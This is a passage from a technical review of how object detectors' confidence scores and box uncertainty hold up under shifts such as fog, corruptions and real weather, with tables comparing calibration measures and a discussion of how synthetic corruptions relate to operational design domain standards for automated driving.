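For ordinary test conditions, their argument is weaker when a developer trains a detector from scratch, because the developer can hold back some training images. It applies better to someone who downloads a finished detector, and better still when the test conditions shift. Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when a detector is adapted to new conditions, recalibrating it without labels from those conditions is difficult, because standard methods assume that the fitting images come from the same distribution as the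 test images. The result on Obj45K supports this. But Cal-DETR doesn't solve the problem either, since its LaECE0 there is even higher than with isotonic regression.

Theory also supports post-hoc calibration only within the original distribution. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that isotonic regression, fitted on fresh data, controls the expected calibration error for yes-or-no outcomes as the dataset grows. Whether a detection is correct at a fixed IoU threshold is such an outcome, but the proof doesn't cover a calibrator applied to images from another distribution.

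*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) similarly reports that, for image classifiers, no calibration-specific training loss consistently beats the standard loss after post-hoc calibration. Calibration under shift improved when the data used to fit the post-hoc method also included images of unfamiliar classes, equal in number to about 10% of the ordinary images. Detectors may behave differently, because a shift also changes which boxes they return.

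Later papers on detectors largely accept the critique and make a narrower claim for training methods. *Correctness Metric Matters* argues that such methods remain worthwhile only if they address a problem that rescaling the finished scores can't fix. It focuses on how a correct box is defined for tiny people in drone images, where a slight displacement can greatly reduce the IoU. A poor definition affects what the network learns, before any calibrator is applied.

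*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) also accepts that post-hoc methods can outperform training methods on ordinary data, but says they fail under shift. In its own results, however, ordinary isotonic regression still roughly halved PETR's D-ECE on corrupted images and in Singapore. The paper proposes a common benchmark for three-dimensional detectors that averages every measure over classes, so that cars don't dominate. This addresses one objection to pooled D-ECE but gives rare, noisy classes more influence.

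Park and colleagues change the unit of evaluation from boxes to real objects. Their object-level calibration error takes all the returned boxes that overlap an object sufficiently and averages their probabilities for each class. With $\bar p(c)$ for the average probability of class $c$, the object's error is

$$\sum_c\bigl(\mathbf 1[c=c^*]-\bar p(c)\bigr)^2,$$

where $c^*$ is the true class and the bracket equals 1 for that class and 0 for the others. A pedestrian with one box at 0.7, and no probability on other classes, contributes 0.09. A missed pedestrian contributes 1. If the detector also returns a duplicate box at 0.1, the average drops to 0.4 and the error rises to 0.36.

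The measure therefore penalises both thresholds that discard real objects and thresholds that keep suppressed duplicates. Its minimum lies near a threshold of 0.3 for Cal-DETR and 0.5 for UP-DETR, which is further evidence against using 0.3 for every detector. But because it excludes boxes that overlap no object, it does not penalise a detector that reports pedestrians on an empty road with a confidence of 0.99. It should be reported with precision for this reason, just as D-ECE should be reported with recall.

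## Do a detector's other uncertainty signals register the shift?

A detector can output a range of plausible positions for each box as well as a confidence score. Developers can also calculate uncertainty signals from its class probabilities or from all its detections in an image. If confidence scores become unreliable in fog, one of these other signals might still warn a planner.

A useful signal has to rise when images get worse, and by enough to match the larger errors. Suppose a detector's typical error in placing the left edge of a car is 4 pixels in clear weather and 10 pixels in fog, while its predicted standard deviation for that edge goes from 4 to 6 pixels. The signal registers the fog but rises too little. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true edge lies within one predicted standard deviation only 45% of the time in fog, compared with 68% in clear weather.

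### Uncertainty about the box

Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, gave DETR, Faster R-CNN and the single-stage detector RetinaNet an extra output that predicts how uncertain each box's corners are. They trained all three on COCO and tested them on five other sets of images. Three were copies of COCO's validation images at corruption severities 1, 3 and 5. Each image has one of 18 types of corruption, assigned in rotation, and keeps that type at every severity. The fourth set has 9,351 OpenImages photographs of COCO's classes, and the fifth has 1,852 photographs without any of those classes.

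They judged the predictions with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual outcome, and lower scores are better here. It is proper if, on average, no prediction scores better than the true distribution, so a detector can't gain by overstating or understating its uncertainty. A proper score also rewards narrow ranges when they are justified, which a calibration error does not.

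One such rule is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a single coordinate with an error of $e$ pixels and a predicted standard deviation of $\sigma$, it is, apart from a constant,

$$\text{NLL}=\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma.$$

The first term penalises a range that is too narrow for the error, and the second penalises a wide range. Another proper rule is the energy score,

$$\text{ES}=\mathbb E\,|Z-z|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,|Z-Z'|,$$

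where $z$ is the true position and $Z$ and $Z'$ are random draws from the predicted distribution. It therefore gives credit for predictions near the truth. For an error of 10 pixels, the two rules give:

| Predicted standard deviation | NLL | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 pixels (too narrow) | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| 10 pixels | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 40 pixels (too wide) | 3.7 | 10.3 |

NLL penalises the wide range much less than the narrow one, while the energy score penalises the wide range more. This matters because Harakeh and Waslander also used the rules as training losses. DETR and RetinaNet, when trained with NLL, predicted wide ranges for good and bad boxes alike. The third loss, direct moment matching (DMM), isn't a proper scoring rule. It pushes each box's predicted variance towards its squared error, and it produced the narrowest ranges.

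### Scores, calibration errors and entropy

Harakeh and Waslander scored correct boxes, loose boxes (IoU between 0.1 and 0.5) and false alarms separately, and left out missed objects. Under shift, class predictions got worse for all three groups. Box predictions also got worse for correct and loose boxes, the two groups that have a true box to compare with. They plot these scores by severity instead of tabulating them.

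The choice of scoring rule affects which detector appears to cope better with shift. On correct boxes in shifted images, DETR trained with NLL has a better NLL than DETR trained with the energy score, but a much worse energy score. The NLL-trained DETR predicts such wide ranges that its NLL hardly changes as the boxes get worse.

NLL can get worse even when the predicted uncertainty grows in proportion to the error. If the error in the example doubled to 20 pixels and the predicted standard deviation also doubled, NLL would still rise from 2.8 to 3.5 because the box is less accurate. Calibration error is a better indicator of whether the uncertainty has grown enough. For boxes, it compares how often true positions fall within the predicted ranges with how often they should. The table gives it for COCO and OpenImages, together with an error for the class probabilities.

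| Detector | Training loss | AP | Box calibration error | Class calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | NLL | 37.1 → 35.2 | 0.051 → 0.033 | 0.074 → 0.097 |
| DETR | DMM | 39.8 → 38.9 | 0.009 → 0.017 | 0.074 → 0.100 |
| DETR | Energy score | 40.0 → 39.3 | 0.007 → 0.017 | 0.073 → 0.099 |
| RetinaNet | NLL | 35.1 → 34.6 | 0.024 → 0.018 | 0.026 → 0.039 |
| RetinaNet | DMM | 36.3 → 34.8 | 0.010 → 0.019 | 0.024 → 0.037 |
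| RetinaNet | Energy score | 36.0 → 35.0 | 0.006 → 0.014 | 0.025 → 0.037 |
| Faster R-CNN | NLL | 37.1 → 34.3 | 0.005 → 0.013 | 0.049 → 0.071 |
| Faster R-CNN | DMM | 37.2 → 34.4 | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.050 → 0.085 |
| Faster R-CNN | Energy score | 37.3 → 34.8 | 0.005 → 0.012 | 0.050 → 0.085 |

Class calibration error rises in all nine rows. Box calibration error rises in seven and falls in the other two, which are the detectors whose ranges were too wide on COCO. The larger errors on OpenImages probably matched those wide ranges better, just as lower precision can make an underconfident detector look better calibrated.

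With the energy score, box calibration error more than doubles for all three detectors, although AP drops by only 0.7 to 2.6 points. OpenImages annotators used a different labelling process, which may explain part of the rise.

The predicted ranges get wider on unfamiliar images, at least for false alarms. Harakeh and Waslander measured this with differential entropy, which increases with the width of the predicted distribution. Entropy was lowest on COCO, higher on OpenImages photographs of known classes and highest on photographs with no known classes. The exception was DETR trained with DMM, whose false alarms had similar entropy on familiar and unfamiliar images. These comparisons don't include the corrupted copies, so they can't show how entropy changes with the severity of the corruption.

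Another result suggests why wider ranges may not be enough. On ordinary COCO images, DETR's entropy falls steadily as boxes fit better. For RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, this holds only between IoUs of about 0.5 and 0.9. Below 0.5, the worst boxes have lower entropy than somewhat better ones. Harakeh and Waslander attribute this to training, in which both detectors learn mainly from boxes in that 0.5 to 0.9 range. If a shift produces more badly placed boxes, more of these detectors' boxes will fall where their uncertainty is least informative.

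*Ev-YOLO* (2026) reports better results with a different method of learning the uncertainty of each box edge. Its detector, trained on KITTI, separated accurate from inaccurate boxes better on nuScenes and on MUSES, a dataset with severe weather, than on KITTI. Its class scores were also better calibrated than those of the ordinary detector, which became considerably overconfident under shift.

### Box ranges from cameras and laser scanners

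*Query2Uncertainty* tests three-dimensional detectors and shows that their box uncertainty responds to corruption, but too weakly or unevenly. The table gives the miscalibration area (the gap between the ranges' intended and actual coverage), in points, on ordinary and corrupted data. The corrupted figures are averages over three severities of the MultiCorrupt corruptions that apply to each sensor, with five corruptions for the cameras and six for the laser scanner.

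| Source of the range | PETR (cameras), position | PETR, size | SECOND (laser), position | SECOND, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, uncalibrated | 4.4 → 5.1 | 4.6 → 6.2 | 4.7 → 6.4 | 4.6 → 6.3 |
| Distance to the object only | 2.4 → 7.4 | 2.4 → 4.7 | 4.7 → 9.9 | 2.1 → 6.1 |
| Detector, temperature scaling | 1.7 → 3.8 | 2.1 → 4.2 | 1.5 → 5.3 | 1.9 → 5.1 |
| Detector, density-aware scaling | 1.5 → 3.5 | 2.1 → 4.2 | 1.5 → 4.0 | 1.8 → 3.9 |

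The distance-only method is a useful control because it calculates the range from the object's distance, so it can't respond to snow or glare at a given distance. On ordinary camera data, it is almost as good as the detector's own ranges after temperature scaling, which rescales each variance by a constant for each class. Under corruption, its error for position triples, while that of the detector's ranges roughly doubles. The detector's position uncertainty therefore seems to carry some information about the corruption. The camera detector has almost no such advantage for size.

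Even so, the calibrated ranges become much less accurate under corruption. The miscalibration area has no sign, so these figures don't show whether the ranges are too narrow or too wide. The measure also covers only boxes that match an object.

The density-aware method lowered PETR's D-ECE in Singapore by using the detector's internal features to measure how familiar each detection is. As test images got brighter, this measure drifted steadily away from its normal values. The method adjusts the predicted variance according to that drift, with a cap of 30% for the camera detector and 15% for the laser detector, which raises the standard deviation by at most 14% and 7%. If corruption doubled the errors, this adjustment would be far too small, but a larger cap could worsen the predicted ranges on ordinary data.

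Its benefit depends on the corruption. For the laser detector's positions, it reduced the miscalibration area from 5.2 to 3.2 points in fog and from 4.5 to 2.2 in snow, but raised it from 7.6 to 8.9 when the scans were spatially misaligned. A misaligned scan may still produce normal-looking features in the detector, which would give little warning that the positions are wrong.

The same familiarity measure can also adjust confidence scores. The next table compares their D-ECE after isotonic regression without and with it.

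| Corruption | PETR, without → with | SECOND, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.5 → 7.2 | 7.4 → 9.0 |
| Fog | 5.9 → 6.9 | 6.4 → 7.0 |
| Motion blur | 6.3 → 6.7 | 4.7 → 4.9 |
| Brightness | 9.1 → 8.7 | – |
| Darkness | 8.4 → 6.5 | – |
| Fewer laser beams | – | 8.6 → 6.8 |
| Fewer laser points | – | 4.4 → 4.3 |
| Spatial misalignment | – | 11.0 → 9.3 |
| Average | 7.4 → 7.2 | 7.1 → 6.9 |

Average D-ECE improves slightly for both detectors, but it gets worse in fog for both, and in snow for the laser detector, SECOND. Most of the gain for the camera detector, PETR, comes from darkness. The evidence that familiarity helps is stronger for LaECE, which also accounts for position. On corrupted data, the method lowers LaECE from 24.3 to 22.2 for PETR and from 11.1 to 9.3 for SECOND.

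Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, two common alternatives, were poorly calibrated even on ordinary data. Monte Carlo dropout runs the detector several times with random parts of the network switched off, while a deep ensemble combines several separately trained networks. Both use the disagreement between outputs as the uncertainty. For PETR's positions, their miscalibration areas were 35.9 and 28.9 points, compared with 4.4 for the range the detector predicts directly. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to crowded scenes, where it is hard to tell which boxes from different runs belong to the same object.

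They also tried the energy score as a training loss. On camera data, it produced a larger position error (6.9 points on ordinary data and 8.2 under corruption) than their usual loss, which is equivalent to NLL. For the laser detector, it produced a smaller error on ordinary data (3.4 against 4.7) and about the same error under corruption. The advantage of the energy score in Harakeh and Waslander's tests therefore doesn't extend to every detector.

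### Class entropy

A detector that assigns a probability to every class also has a predictive entropy,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

A box with a probability of 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "background" has an entropy of 0.33, while an even split between the two gives 0.69. If a detector's uncertainty reflects a shift, its entropy should be higher on the shifted images.

In Huseljic and colleagues' test on traffic classes, entropy did not reflect the shift. DETR and Faster R-CNN had higher calibration error on OpenImages than on COCO, but their entropy histograms looked similar on both datasets.

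Whether entropy works as a warning of shift depends partly on the detector. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that Faster R-CNN's entropy rose clearly on COCO-O, which contains six shifts towards unusual or abstract images. On tattoos, it nearly doubled from 0.80 on COCO to 1.57, and the detector's AP fell by about 76%. RT-DETR lost 69% of its AP on the same images, but its entropy barely changed. YOLOv8's entropy also changed little under the shifts.

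The size of the shift may explain the different results for Faster R-CNN, whose AP fell by only 18% in Huseljic and colleagues' traffic test. Photographs from another collection can change how often detections with a given probability are correct without changing the probabilities much, whereas a tattoo of a dog looks unlike anything in the training set.

The entropy histogram also depends on which detections it includes. Huseljic and colleagues included boxes that matched an object and objects that the detector missed, but left out false alarms because most are confident predictions of background. They treated each miss as a certain prediction of background, with an entropy of zero, so additional misses add zeros to the histogram even if the detector has become less certain about the objects it still finds. Harakeh and Waslander, who measured uncertainty about the box instead of the class,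 saw their clearest rise in entropy among false alarms, which this test excluded.

Huseljic and colleagues found that their detectors confidently predicted background on images without any known classes, so entropy was even lower than on ordinary images. They give the example of a detector trained on traffic, whose output for a flock of sheep on the road would look the same as for an empty road.

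### One score for the whole image

Oksuz and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about images without known objects because they used the uncertainty score behind their rejection rule. This score is one minus confidence, averaged over an image's three most confident detections. If a detector finds only background, it returns no confident boxes, so the image's uncertainty score is high.

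AUROC measures how well this score separates images with known objects from images without them. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image without known objects gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen image with them, so guessing gives 50%. The three-box average reached 94.1–94.8% for the four detectors on everyday images and 97.3–97.6% for the two on driving images.

The result depends heavily on how many boxes are averaged. For Faster R-CNN on everyday images, averaging uncertainty over the three most confident boxes gives an AUROC of 94.1%. Averaging over all boxes lowers it to 84.1%, because the detections, up to 100 per image, include many low-confidence ones on background. Summing the uncertainties instead gives 20.9%, far worse than guessing, because images with more detections then get higher uncertainty scores.

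The type of signal also matters. On a version of Faster R-CNN trained with the energy score, confidence gave an AUROC of 94.1%, class entropy 92.8% and the entropy of the box distribution 86.4%. Oksuz and colleagues suggest that class scores do better because the classifier also learns from very many background regions, which discourages it from being confident about everything.

Much of this success may come from recognising that an image contains no known object, which is easier than recognising unfamiliar conditions. Their rejection cut-off also relies on the absence of known objects, since they set it using ordinary images with the objects blanked out. An empty road on a clear day could therefore get a high uncertainty. For everyday images, AUROC is also lower when the unknown objects come from Objects365 (84–86%) than when the images show house numbers (above 99%).

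For Faster R-CNN on everyday images, the distribution of uncertainty scores shifted towards higher values as corruption severity rose from 1 to 3 to 5, and AP was lower in groups of images with higher uncertainty. This is good evidence that the score rises with difficulty, but it doesn't show that a given score corresponds to the same accuracy at every severity.

Ranking images well also doesn't guarantee a good cut-off. ATSS had a slightly higher AUROC than Faster R-CNN on driving images (97.6% against 97.3%), but it scored lower on a measure that balances correct acceptances and correct rejections of images (85.8% against 91.0%).

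### Which detections carry the warning?

Park and colleagues tested whether an image-level signal tracks accuracy on individual images after a shift. They trained UP-DETR, Deformable DETR, Cal-DETR and DINO on COCO, computed AP separately for each test image, and measured the linear correlation between AP and several confidence-based scores.

Their proposed score uses the detections that a threshold keeps and those it discards:

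$$\text{score}=\overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{kept}}-\lambda\,\overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{discarded}}.$$

Discarded boxes can be informative because training doesn't always push the confidence of spare predictions all the way to zero. If a prediction has a probability $P$ of being the one matched to the object, the confidence that minimises the training loss is

$$\frac{P}{P+w(1-P)},$$

where $w$ is the weight of errors on background, typically 0.1. With $P$ at 1%, the best confidence is 0.09. With $P$ at 10%, it is already 0.53. When the detector is unsure which prediction belongs to the object, the spare predictions therefore become noticeably more confident, and subtracting their average lowers the score for that image.

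The table averages the correlations over the four detectors. Its last row uses human annotations to match a prediction to each object. Such annotations are not available on the road, but this row shows how much information the confidences contain.

| Score | COCO | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence of the 100 most confident boxes | −0.60 | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Mean confidence of boxes above 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
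| Kept minus discarded boxes | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Kept minus discarded boxes, chosen with annotations | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Of the practical options, the proposed score correlates best with accuracy on all three datasets, but the correlation weakens under shift. The score accounts for nearly 40% of the variation in accuracy between images on COCO and about 10% in fog. Most of the decline occurs between COCO and clear Cityscapes, so fog isn't the main cause.

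When annotations are used to choose the detections, the correlation stays almost the same on all three datasets. The detectors' confidences therefore still contain information about which images are difficult, but a fixed threshold no longer recovers it. One explanation is that the annotation-based choice includes a prediction for every object, even a pedestrian whose score has fallen to 0.05. The threshold discards that prediction, so its low confidence no longer lowers the average of the kept boxes and is hard to distinguish from that of a spare prediction.

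These correlations measure how well a score ranks images within one dataset. If fog lowered AP by 20 points on every image and left all the scores unchanged, the correlation would stay the same, even though the scores had not responded to the shift at all.

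## What do synthetic shifts fail to represent about real operating conditions?

The results on corrupted images and synthetic fog apply to driving only if the altered images affect a detector much as real weather does, and few studies have tested that assumption directly.

### Do synthetic scores predict real ones?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, make the best case for synthetic tests. They studied semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Their networks were all trained on Cityscapes and covered 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, with designs from 2015 to 2023. They tested each network on the Cityscapes validation set with each of the 15 common corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC's photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night.

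They measured each network's mean IoU on each set, where mean IoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class, averaged over the classes. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two scores across the networks. The correlation is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation | Variance accounted for | Rough 95% range |
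|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four together | 0.759 | 58% | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The ranges in the last column are calculated as if the 26 combinations were independent. Many share a backbone or an architecture, so the true uncertainty is larger.

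A network's average accuracy over the 15 corruptions predicts its accuracy in real weather fairly well, and its lowest accuracy on any one of them predicts it slightly better. With two other measures of accuracy, the correlations were between 0.69 and 0.86.

Individual corruptions are less dependable. Synthetic snow ranks the networks well even though it looks unlike real snow, so a corruption doesn't have to look realistic to rank them well. Synthetic fog predicts little about real fog. Frost, which lays a photograph of frost over the image, does better, but the two ranges overlap and the difference could be chance. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images brighter. None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain.

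Frost and fog may still do different kinds of damage, despite the frost result. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting robustness benchmark, keeps corruptions separate even when they have similar effects on the ranking of models, because the models may fail on them in different ways.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to collect images of real bad weather to test robustness, but their correlations support only the narrower conclusion that synthetic tests can help to choose between models. If three networks scored 60, 50 and 40 on corrupted images and 30, 25 and 20 in real weather, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the synthetic scores were twice as high as the real ones.

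Differences in overall network quality may also explain much of the correlation. A better network tends to do better on clear, corrupted and foggy images, so its score on clean Cityscapes images might predict its ACDC score nearly as well as its score on corrupted images does. Comparing the share of clean accuracy that each network keeps on corrupted images and on ACDC would show whether the corruptions add any information. Overall quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the correlation between synthetic and real fog should then have been higher.

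The study included no detectors or confidence scores. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, from the same group, tests detectors only on synthetic corruptions. There is little reason to expect calibration error to transfer from synthetic to real conditions as well as accuracy does. For example, Faster R-CNN's D-ECE halved in synthetic fog in one study and rose in real fog in another.

### Poor transfer from synthetic to real

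Michaelis and colleagues tested one detector, Faster R-CNN, in both synthetic and real conditions. They trained it in three ways: on ordinary images, on copies restyled to look like paintings, and on both together. The table gives average precision (AP).

| Test images | Ordinary | Repainted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C (synthetic) | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, densest fog (synthetic) | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
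| BDD100K, rain (real) | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow (real) | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, night (real) | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Training on both sets of images gives the best result in every row, which supports the view that robustness to corruption and to real weather are connected. But the gains are smaller in real conditions. The combined training recovers 21% of the AP that the detector lost on Cityscapes-C and 42% of the loss in dense synthetic fog, but only 14% in real snow and 12% at night.

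A detector trained only on repainted images beats one trained on ordinary images on both synthetic sets, but it is clearly worse in real rain, in real snow and at night. Someone who used Cityscapes-C to choose between the two detectors would pick the worse one for BDD100K. The dataset may explain part of this, because training only on repainted images also did worse on COCO-C, scoring 14.1 against 18.2 for ordinary training.

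*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) also found that an image classifier's robustness to synthetic shifts often differs from its robustness to natural ones. Training on more data was the main change that helped across natural shifts.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites evidence that robustness to synthetic blur is a good predictor of robustness to real blur, but also experiments that found no correlation between the traditional corruptions and natural shifts. It therefore proposes a way to choose sets of corruptions that predict natural robustness better than existing benchmarks do. This seems more promising than asking whether synthetic tests work in general.

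### What the renderings leave out

Foggy Cityscapes applies a single fog density to the whole scene, whereas real fog can lie in banks. Taylor lists the dataset's homogeneous daytime fog as a limitation. At a density of 0.02 per metre, 37% of the light from a car 50 m away reaches the camera. If a bank with twice that density covered half of the view and the rest were clear, the figure at that distance would be 14% for cars in the bank and 100% for cars outside it. A detector might have a better average score in this scene than in even fog and still miss every car in the bank.

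**Glare and halos.** The fog formula adds scattered daylight, using a single brightness value for the whole image. At night, the light comes from headlights and street lamps, so fog glows around each lamp and in front of the car's own headlights. Even in clear air, an oncoming headlight can hide a pedestrian beside it. The common corruptions don't simulate glare from lamps or a low sun.

A wet road reflects lamps and vehicles, which could cause false alarms as well as misses. The usual synthetic corruptions don't include rain, so they don't include wet roads. BDD100K's "rainy" images contain many wet roads, but the AP reported for them doesn't measure how many reflections a detector would mistake for objects at its operating threshold.

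One synthetic corruption, spatter, imitates liquid on a lens, but it is reserved for tuning and doesn't count towards a detector's benchmark score. Michaelis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which simulated raindrops on the windscreen made a detector trained on KITTI less accurate. Unlike fog, drops stay in place on the glass while the scene moves behind them, so they can obscure the same part of the image for many frames.

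**Noise inside the camera.** The common corruptions add noise to finished images, usually to each pixel independently. In a real camera, noise arises in the sensor, before the camera fills in missing colours, smooths the image, adjusts the contrast and compresses the result. If smoothing replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it, for example, the standard deviation of independent noise drops from 12 to 4. The noise in neighbouring pixels, which share six of their nine inputs, then has a correlation of 0.67. This turns sharp specks into faint blotches, and a detector's response to the specks may not predict its response to the blotches. The newer corruptions in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* include one for low light and one that imitates the noise of a camera's high-sensitivity setting.

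The standard recipe applies one corruption at a time, but real conditions often occur together. A rainy night combines darkness, sensor noise, wet roads, drops on the glass and oncoming headlights. Adding up the loss from each corruption wouldn't reliably estimate their combined effect, because a car barely visible in fog may disappear once it is also dark. Testing every pair of the 15 corruptions at every pair of severities would require 2,625 versions of each image instead of 75.

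### Severity levels have no physical units

A manufacturer can't tell whether fog at severity 3 falls inside an ODD that permits fog down to a visibility of 200 m, because the severity levels set the parameters of an image effect rather than the measurable road conditions used to define an ODD.

The British Standards Institution (BSI)'s *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), known as PAS 1883, sets out such quantities. BSI withdrew this version in March 2025, but it is still useful for comparison because it gives explicit units and classes. Its content informed the international standard ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). The current British document, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to using that standard.

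| Condition | BSI's description in 2020 | Synthetic tests | Photographed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour, with the period and area of measurement | None among the 15 common corruptions | A label such as "rainy" |
| Falling snow | Visibility: light above 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km | Severity 1 to 5 | A label such as "snowy" |
| Fog | Distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% | Severity 1 to 5, or a visibility of 150 to 600 m in Foggy Cityscapes | A label such as "fog" |
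| Light | Day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux, plus the sun's position and artificial lights | Severity 1 to 5 for brightness | A label such as "night" |
| Road surface | Wet, icy, flooded, snow-covered or contaminated | As in the original photographs | Sometimes visible, rarely labelled |
| Traffic | Density, flow, types of road user and special vehicles | As in the original photographs | Whatever was on the road |

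Unlike the other synthetic tests, Foggy Cityscapes uses the same 5% definition of visibility as BSI, so its images can be compared with the visibility limit of an operational design domain (ODD). An ODD with a minimum visibility of 200 m includes the images with 300 m visibility but not those with 150 m.

Words such as "light" and "heavy" are a poor substitute for measured rain rates because their meaning varies between sources. In a test hall where researchers drove an Audi towards a camera, "light" rain was 16 mm per hour and "heavy" rain was 98. In BSI's classes, light rain is below 2.5 mm per hour, the hall's lower rate is heavy, and its higher rate is violent, just short of a cloudburst.

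A single number doesn't fully describe rain. BSI warns that rainfall can change within seconds and over tens of metres, and that the mix of drop sizes may affect a vehicle's systems. A weather station's hourly average may therefore differ greatly from the rain a passing car encounters.

*CrowdCC* partly links synthetic severity to real weather. For each condition, it identifies two appearance statistics that distinguish real rain or snow images from clean ones. It then requires every synthetic severity level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images on those statistics. This rules out some implausible settings but doesn't convert severity levels into millimetres per hour. The paper also cautions that the check can't establish whether model rankings carry over to natural weather.

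### What photographed sets miss

Photographs of real weather contain the halos, reflections and sensor noise that renderings lack, but they cover only a small part of a typical operational design domain (ODD), which includes roads and traffic as well as weather. A 2022 draft of ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, required developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to find gaps in coverage. It also recommended testing outside the ODD, since a vehicle may meet conditions that its designers excluded.

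Sorting images by weather can overlook the circumstances that cause failures. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on hazards that arise without any equipment fault, uses "triggering condition" to mean a specific condition that sets off a system's reaction and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. In its example, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, which might be an unusual angle on a sunny day. In a benchmark that averages all its clear images, this would be one false alarm among thousands.

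Triggering conditions can also build up gradually from several causes. ISO mentions ice on a sensor and the optical properties of a windscreen as relevant factors, but test images rarely record such details.

#### Persistence over time

Errors that persist across frames matter more than intermittent ones, even when recall on single images is the same. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 30% of frames, independently each time, the chance of missing that person in ten consecutive frames is about six in a million. If the misses all come from a drop on the lens that covers the pedestrian throughout, the chance is close to 30%.

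The BDD100K detection images can't separate these cases, because annotators drew boxes on only one frame of each video, ten seconds after its start.

An average over mixed conditions can also hide a sustained rise in missed objects. Taylor points out that weather lasts for minutes and may be rare in the images used to set a threshold. Suppose a detector misses 18% of objects in clear weather and 58% in fog, and fog makes up 5% of the images. The average miss rate is 20%, which meets a 20% limit, but the detector misses 58% of objects throughout a ten-minute drive in fog.

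#### Behaviour of road users

Synthetic weather leaves the traffic as it was on a clear day. In real rain or fog, drivers may slow down, leave larger gaps and switch on their lights, and pedestrians may put up hoods and umbrellas. These changes can make objects easier or harder to detect.

Synthetic shifts also miss changes in how the vehicle drives. BSI describes a system allowed to drive at up to 70 miles per hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. With a camera exposure of a hundredth of a second, the car moves 31 cm per exposure at the higher speed and 18 cm at the lower one. Adding synthetic rain to images taken at the higher speed would therefore combine rain with too much motion blur.

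#### Rare objects

BSI's traffic attributes include animals, ambulances and police vehicles, while the usual Cityscapes detection tests cover eight classes of people and vehicles. Even a test set with the right classes could still contain too few examples of rare objects. If a type of object appears in one of every 10,000 images, a test set of 500 images has only about a 5% chance of containing it. Measuring a detector's calibration on such objects would take many examples at each confidence level. Larger general collections may not supply enough, so developers would have to search for these objects or stage them.

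#### Missing labels

Annotators can't draw a box around a pedestrian they can't see. In a hypothetical set of night images with 100 pedestrians, they label 80. A detector returns 70 boxes, of which 52 are on labelled pedestrians, 8 are on pedestrians the annotators overlooked and 10 contain no pedestrian.

| | All 100 pedestrians | The 80 labelled pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 65% |
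| Precision | 86% | 74% |

The detector appears to find more pedestrians and raise more false alarms than it really does. The lower measured precision can make a calibrated detector look overconfident, as can a second dataset's labelling rules. Labels from other sensors or from views in better light can reduce the problem.

Synthetic tests avoid this problem by keeping the bounding boxes from the original clear images, but they then count some objects that no camera-based detector could find. ISO notes that a complete and objective description of a scene is possible only in simulation.

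### Weighting conditions by exposure

Mean performance under corruption (mPC) weights its 15 corruptions equally and excludes clear images. Eleven of the 15 are noise, blur or digital effects, so these get 73% of the weight. Datasets of real photographs don't provide realistic weights either, because researchers deliberately collect images of bad weather.

To estimate the error a vehicle would experience, each condition needs a weight equal to its share of the driving. With $w_c$ for that share and $e_c$ for the error in condition $c$,

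$$E=\sum_c w_c\,e_c.$$

The weights can reverse a comparison. In the hypothetical example below, the error is the share of objects missed. The ODD column gives the share of objects that a vehicle encounters in each condition.

| Condition | Weight in the benchmark | Weight in the ODD | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 85% | 25% | 20% |
| Noise, blur and digital effects | 11/15 | 2% | 40% | 55% |
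| Snow and frost | 2/15 | 4% | 50% | 40% |
| Fog | 1/15 | 4% | 45% | 30% |
| Strong brightness | 1/15 | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| **Benchmark average** | | | **41%** | **49%** |
| **Average for the ODD** | | | **27%** | **22%** |

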